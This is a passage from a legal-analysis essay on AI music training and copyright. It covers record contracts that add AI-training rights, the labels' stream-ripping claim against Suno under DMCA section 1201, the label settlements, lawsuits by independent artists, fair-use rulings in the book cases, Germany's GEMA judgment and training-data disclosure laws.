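Companies have since begun to write AI training into musicians' contracts. Wieduwilt's *Labels are quietly adding AI training rights to record contracts* summarises an investigation of the practice that Billboard published on 21 April 2026. B1 Recordings, Sony's dance label, had given itself "unlimited, exclusive rights" to use recordings in generative AI systems. An October 2025 agreement from Believe, a French distributor, allowed the company to license music to "research, train, develop and test gen AI models". BMG's German distribution contract included an "AI Right" over songs created during its term. Some other companies rely on broad licensing language that they originally wrote for deals with TikTok and Instagram.

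All of this came to light after Jordan's December 2024 video, so it can't confirm what he had seen at the time. But if he was talking about contracts, it shows he was right to worry. The Believe agreement matters most for musicians like him, because someone who owns every right in an album can still hand over the training rights by accepting a distributor's terms. Colin Morrissey, a lawyer quoted in the investigation, said AI clauses were "starting to creep" into deals with smaller distributors, where musicians have less power to negotiate.

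Musicians who object can win some concessions. The manager Jimmy Hession persuaded B1 to give his client Paul Harris approval over individual AI uses. But Harris has no say if Sony licenses all or much of its catalogue to an AI company at once. Large music companies often license that way. The labels still suing Suno cited their full-catalogue licences with streaming services as evidence that they embrace new technology in a May 2026 filing, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World posted as *Proposed Second Amended Complaint in UMG v. Suno* (2026).

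Public promises that artists can opt in may also lead musicians to assume that the choice covers training. Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that artists could opt in to any use of their music in AI-generated songs, and a Universal executive made a similar promise. According to Wieduwilt, these promises cover what a service generates, not the use of recordings to train it. AXS TV likewise reported that deal announcements often include a way for artists to keep their name or likeness out of generated songs but rarely mention training. Jason Boyarski, a music lawyer, said some labels had already decided that they "technically don't need special approvals to train".

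On 12 August 2026, BMG licensed its recordings and songs for Suno's new models and settled with Suno over its past use of BMG's works, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. A company can therefore give the consent and receive the payment that Jordan asks for, even when musicians have agreed to nothing beyond an earlier contract.

The American Federation of Musicians, a union, is trying to change this through collective bargaining, which is close to the labour approach Parker and Goldenfein recommend. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* describes a campaign in which the union asked the major labels for consent, credit and compensation when they license performances for AI training. Its members include session players, who usually own no copyright in the recordings they play on. If a court ruled that training requires the copyright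 owner's permission, the ruling would give those players no right to refuse and no share of the fee, so they would have to get both from the labels.

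## Settlements, new evidence and rulings from 2025 to December 2026

### How Suno got the recordings

Suno did not explain in its August 2024 answer how it had collected tens of millions of recordings. In May 2025 it told the labels that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with free tools such as YT-DL and YT-DLP. This came out in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must answer the other's questions and hand over documents. On 19 September 2025 the labels asked the court to let them add a claim about these downloads, according to Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels Ask to Add 'Stream Ripping' Claim in AI Music Suit* (2025). Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* notes that the AI company Anthropic had agreed a few weeks earlier to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

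YouTube lets people play a recording but not keep an unrestricted copy. UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes how YouTube enforces this limit. Each video has a page that users see and a hidden address for the media file. YouTube encrypts the address with a "rolling cipher", which it changes from time to time. Stream-ripping tools get past the cipher and save the file.

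How Suno obtained the files is a separate legal question from whether it could train on them. Fair use is a defence to copying, but the stream-ripping claim rests on section 1201 of the DMCA, which forbids circumventing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. Someone who does that breaks the rule at once, whatever they do with the file afterwards. Universal and Sony argue that fair use is no defence to circumvention. If they are right, Suno could be liable for the downloads even if its training was fair use. A company that trained on CDs it had bought would not face this claim, but it would still need a licence or a fair-use defence for the training copies.

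Suno objected that the labels were confusing access with copying. Section 1201 forbids bypassing an access control. If a technology only prevents copying, the law forbids dealing in tools to bypass it, but not bypassing it. Suno said YouTube's cipher only prevents copying, because anyone can already watch the videos for free.

In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (2026), Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV rejected that argument for now and allowed the claim on 18 August 2026. He compared the cipher with DVD encryption, which courts have treated as an access control because a licensed player is the only authorised way in, even though anyone with one can watch the film. Suno relied on a case about printer software, in which an appeals court said that a lock on the back door does not control access to a house with an unlocked front door. Saylor answered that the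 labels had described only one way in, the YouTube player, and that the player probably has to go through the cipher.

At this stage Saylor had to assume that the labels' allegations were true. He said it was not yet clear how the downloading tools work. If they open the file with a key that YouTube issues in the ordinary way, Suno may not have circumvented anything. An earlier court had held that logging in to a website with someone else's password is not circumvention, because the user uses the lock as designed. In April, Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York had let Sony pursue the same claim against Udio, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026), and he too left the technical question for later.

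The claim carries damages of up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. At one act per recording, the 560 recordings in the first Suno suit would bring at most $1.4 million, compared with $84 million for wilful infringement. So for Universal and Sony, the claim is mainly a fallback in case Suno's fair-use defence succeeds.

### The settlements and the musicians' share

While the stream-ripping request was pending, two of the three major label groups began to settle. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno in November. Sony is still suing both companies, and Universal is still suing Suno. AI Law Wiki's *News Major Labels Settle Suno Udio 2026* (2026) reported that Universal's talks with Suno had stalled over fees and equity, though a wiki is weak evidence for private negotiations.

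The deals also cover future products. Universal is building what it calls a "licensed and protected" environment with Udio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. Suno launched its v6 models with Warner and BMG in September 2026. By then it could afford to pay for music. It had more than two million paying subscribers and annual recurring revenue above $300 million as of February, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026).

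The music companies receive the settlement money, and they have not published the sums or how they will divide them. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno fights to keep Warner Music settlement terms away from UMG* reported that Suno resisted showing its Warner agreement to Universal and Sony, arguing that they would get "a blueprint of the terms" on which it had settled identical claims. Universal and Sony could use the price in negotiations. If Warner obtained a substantial fee for training, they could also cite it in court as evidence that a market for training licences exists.

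A signed artist's share depends on their contract with the label, but session musicians may have no contractual right to a share. *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (Tech Times, June 2026) reported that the American Federation of Musicians had sued both groups over the proceeds. The union presumably has to rely on its labour agreements with the labels, because most of its members have no claim under copyright law. The suit is the clearest sign so far that an AI company's payment to a label does not settle what the label owes the musicians who played on its records.

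Musicians who own their recordings get nothing from these settlements and have no label to argue with. A commentary in Loyola Law School's Entertainment Law Review discussed genres such as dancehall, where artists, small labels and small distributors often own the rights. It argued that Suno was unlikely to have asked these smaller owners for licences if it did not get them from the major companies.

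### Independent artists go to court

Tony Justice, an independent country artist, has brought a proposed class action against Suno, which would also cover other musicians if the court approves. On 20 August 2026, Judge Saylor refused to dismiss most of the suit. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno* reported that he dismissed only the claim under a Tennessee consumer law, which the plaintiffs said they had cited by mistake.

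Justice can proceed with his stream-ripping claim, which is like the one in the labels' suit. He also claims that Suno's songs infringe, which Universal and Sony do not currently allege. Section 114(b) is a serious obstacle to that second claim if he relies on his recordings, but not if a generated song copied a melody he owns.

The stream-ripping claim may be especially useful to musicians who never registered their work. The registration rule for statutory damages applies to infringement, while a different section covers damages for circumvention and sets them at $200 to $2,500 per act. A musician with a 30-track album on YouTube could ask for between $6,000 and $75,000 if Suno had ripped every track. They would still have to show that Suno took those tracks and that the cipher counts as an access control.

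In early September 2026 the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians filed another proposed class action in Massachusetts. They accuse Suno of exploiting their identities, including their voices, without consent. Suno said the claims had no merit. On 30 November, Houghton (2026) reported in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* that the Chicks and 15 others had joined, and that the judge had refused to dismiss the case. Because these claims concern the person rather than the recording, a singer can bring them even if a label owns every master, but they are less useful to a musician who mostly makes instrumental music.

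Owners of other rights have also sued Suno. Chen (2026) reports in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* that the publisher Round Hill filed a copyright suit in August 2026, and that groups that own rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's tracks followed in November. Each new plaintiff makes it harder for Suno to end the litigation through deals with a few large companies.

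### The second Suno suit

Discovery also gave Universal and Sony access to Suno's training data. They searched it with Audible Magic, a service that identifies recordings from their sound, and asked to add 61,026 recordings to the 560 in their case. Saylor refused on the same day that he allowed the stream-ripping claim. He wrote that "the magnitude of the alleged infringement is not a defense", but that so many additions would complicate and delay the case. He said its main question was fair use, and Suno was entitled to a timely answer. He also noted that the labels could bring a separate suit. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *UMG Recordings denied bid to add 61,026 additional works to 1st suit* (2026) described this as the lesser of two unappealing options.

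Universal and Sony filed the second Suno suit on 18 September 2026, over 60,202 recordings. The maximum damages for infringement are $9.03 billion. Stream ripping could add about $150 million, assuming one act per recording. According to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), a summary by a site that tracks AI copyright cases, the companies said they had named only 560 recordings in 2024 because Suno would not tell them what it had used. Even with their resources, they had therefore needed a lawsuit and two years to produce a proper list of works.

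The new suit also covers v6, the model that Suno launched with Warner and BMG. Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that Universal and Sony argue Suno indirectly trained v6 on unlicensed music. If they are right, Suno used some owners' music without a licence even though it had licences from others.

Sony had already done the same in New York. After Hellerstein refused to enlarge Sony's case against Udio, the company filed a second one in July 2026 over 30,117 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. The maximum damages in the second case are about $4.5 billion.

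### Suno's October 2026 answer

Suno answered the second suit on 20 October 2026. It admitted using YT-DLP to obtain audio from YouTube for training, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It denied that this was unlawful and said it did not know whether the labels owned the 60,202 recordings. It again pleaded fair use and copyright misuse, alleging that the labels were trying to extend a monopoly over music.

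In 2024 Suno had said that it collected files from the "open Internet" while "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". The two answers are compatible if read narrowly, because most music on YouTube requires neither payment nor a password. But Suno did not mention YouTube or the download tool in the earlier answer, and few readers would have guessed that it was saving files from a service that offered them for streaming. If a court decides that the rolling cipher controls access, the cipher would fall under "and the like", and Suno would have been bypassing the kind of barrier it said it respected.

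Ten days later Suno asked Saylor to stay, or pause, the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. It argued that the cases share the same facts and defences, and that one ruling could settle most of the dispute. Saylor had said in his August order that he could pause a parallel case, which gives the request some support. News searches covering November 2026 found no decision on it.

Saylor has not ruled on fair use either. The parties will ask him to do so in motions for summary judgment, but he has repeatedly postponed the filing deadline. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants extension in UMG v Suno* (2025) gives the deadline as 19 June 2026. It later became 8 January 2027 and then 9 April. On 30 October Saylor moved it to 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A decision is therefore unlikely before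 the second half of 2027, three years after the labels sued. Suno can keep selling subscriptions in the meantime unless a court orders it to stop.

### Fair-use rulings in other cases

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled within days of each other on training AI with books. The AI companies won on training in both cases, but the judges disagreed about one kind of market harm, the kind that matters most for music.

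In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was highly transformative, meaning that its purpose was very different from that of the books. The authors feared a flood of competing books. Alsup compared that to complaining that schools teach children to write, and said that copyright does not protect authors from this sort of competition. But he held that Anthropic's keeping of pirated copies in a permanent library was a separate use and was not fair. The $1.5 billion settlement followed from that part of the ruling.

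Universal and Sony would like Saylor to separate Suno's downloads from its training, as the Anthropic ruling did. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic took books from pirate libraries that had no right to offer them, whereas the labels had put many of their recordings on YouTube themselves. If Suno did anything wrong, it was keeping copies of recordings that YouTube had only allowed it to play.

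Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he thought Alsup had dismissed market harm too easily. He reasoned that a model, unlike a child who learns to write, can help people produce an enormous number of books, which could reduce sales of the original works even if none of the new books copied them. This theory is known as market dilution, and Chhabria expected it to defeat fair use in many cases. Meta won because the 13 authors who sued had offered almost no evidence of this harm.

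The market dilution argument suits the labels' case well because generated songs draw on the same streaming royalties as recorded ones, and the labels have had time to gather evidence. In their second complaint, they cited a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its new daily uploads in July 2026. That is good evidence of volume, but it is weaker as evidence of harm because a track that nobody plays takes no royalties from anyone. The labels also need figures for listening and lost income.

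Both California judges rejected as circular the simpler argument that owners lose the fees they could have charged for training. The Warner and BMG licences may therefore help Universal and Sony less than the size of those deals suggests. In both rulings, the models had not given users substantial copies of the authors' books, whereas the labels got Suno and Udio to produce songs with melodies nearly identical to those of existing songs.

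In May 2025, a month before Chhabria ruled, the US Copyright Office took a similar position in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. It said that some training would be fair use and some would not. For example, it said that a model trained on recordings to generate new ones is aimed at the same listeners as the originals, while a model trained to remove unwanted distortion has a more distinct purpose. The Office also endorsed the market dilution theory, but acknowledged that no court had yet settled the point. It said that knowingly using pirated sources should count against an AI company but not decide the case on its own. Judges may find the report persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

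On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence to train a rival search tool on case summaries from the legal database Westlaw. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), so the decision does not resolve Suno's main argument. But it helps the labels on competition, because ROSS, like Suno, had used a company's material to build a product for the same customers. The trial judge had also counted harm to a potential market for training data, which the California judges would not do.

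None of these decisions binds Saylor. Alsup and Chhabria are trial judges in another state, and the Third Circuit covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. A ruling more relevant to music may come first from California, where music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing on 30 October 2026, the judge called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the AI outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Even that ruling would be about lyrics, and Suno could argue that section 114(b) makes recordings different.

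### The German judgment

In Germany, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, sued Suno in January 2025 over six well-known songs. On 31 July 2026 Munich Regional Court I ruled that Suno had infringed copyright and ordered it to disclose the revenue it had made unlawfully, as Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026) reported. According to *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs or that it had used stream ripping to get them.

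German law has no general fair-use defence, so Suno could not rely on its main US argument. GEMA sued on behalf of songwriters, whose compositions are outside the labels' US suits. The judgment shows that Suno can lose to owners who prove what it copied, but it has no force in Massachusetts and covers only six songs. It may not be final. Schwarzkopp (2026) reported in September, in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, that Suno disagreed with the judgment and was considering its options, including an appeal.

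### What disclosure laws require

Existing disclosure laws give little help to musicians who cannot afford discovery. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. They must describe its sources or owners and disclose whether it includes copyrighted material, but they do not have to list individual works. A company can therefore comply without telling a musician whether it copied a particular album.

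The European Union's AI Act requires a similar public summary from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. This summary doesn't have to list individual works either, and it is unclear whether a model that only generates music counts as general-purpose.

The proposed TRAIN Act in the US Congress would come much closer to what an independent musician needs. It would let copyright owners subpoena a company's records without first suing for infringement, if they believed in good faith that the company had trained on their work. If the company refused to comply, a court could presume that it had copied the work.
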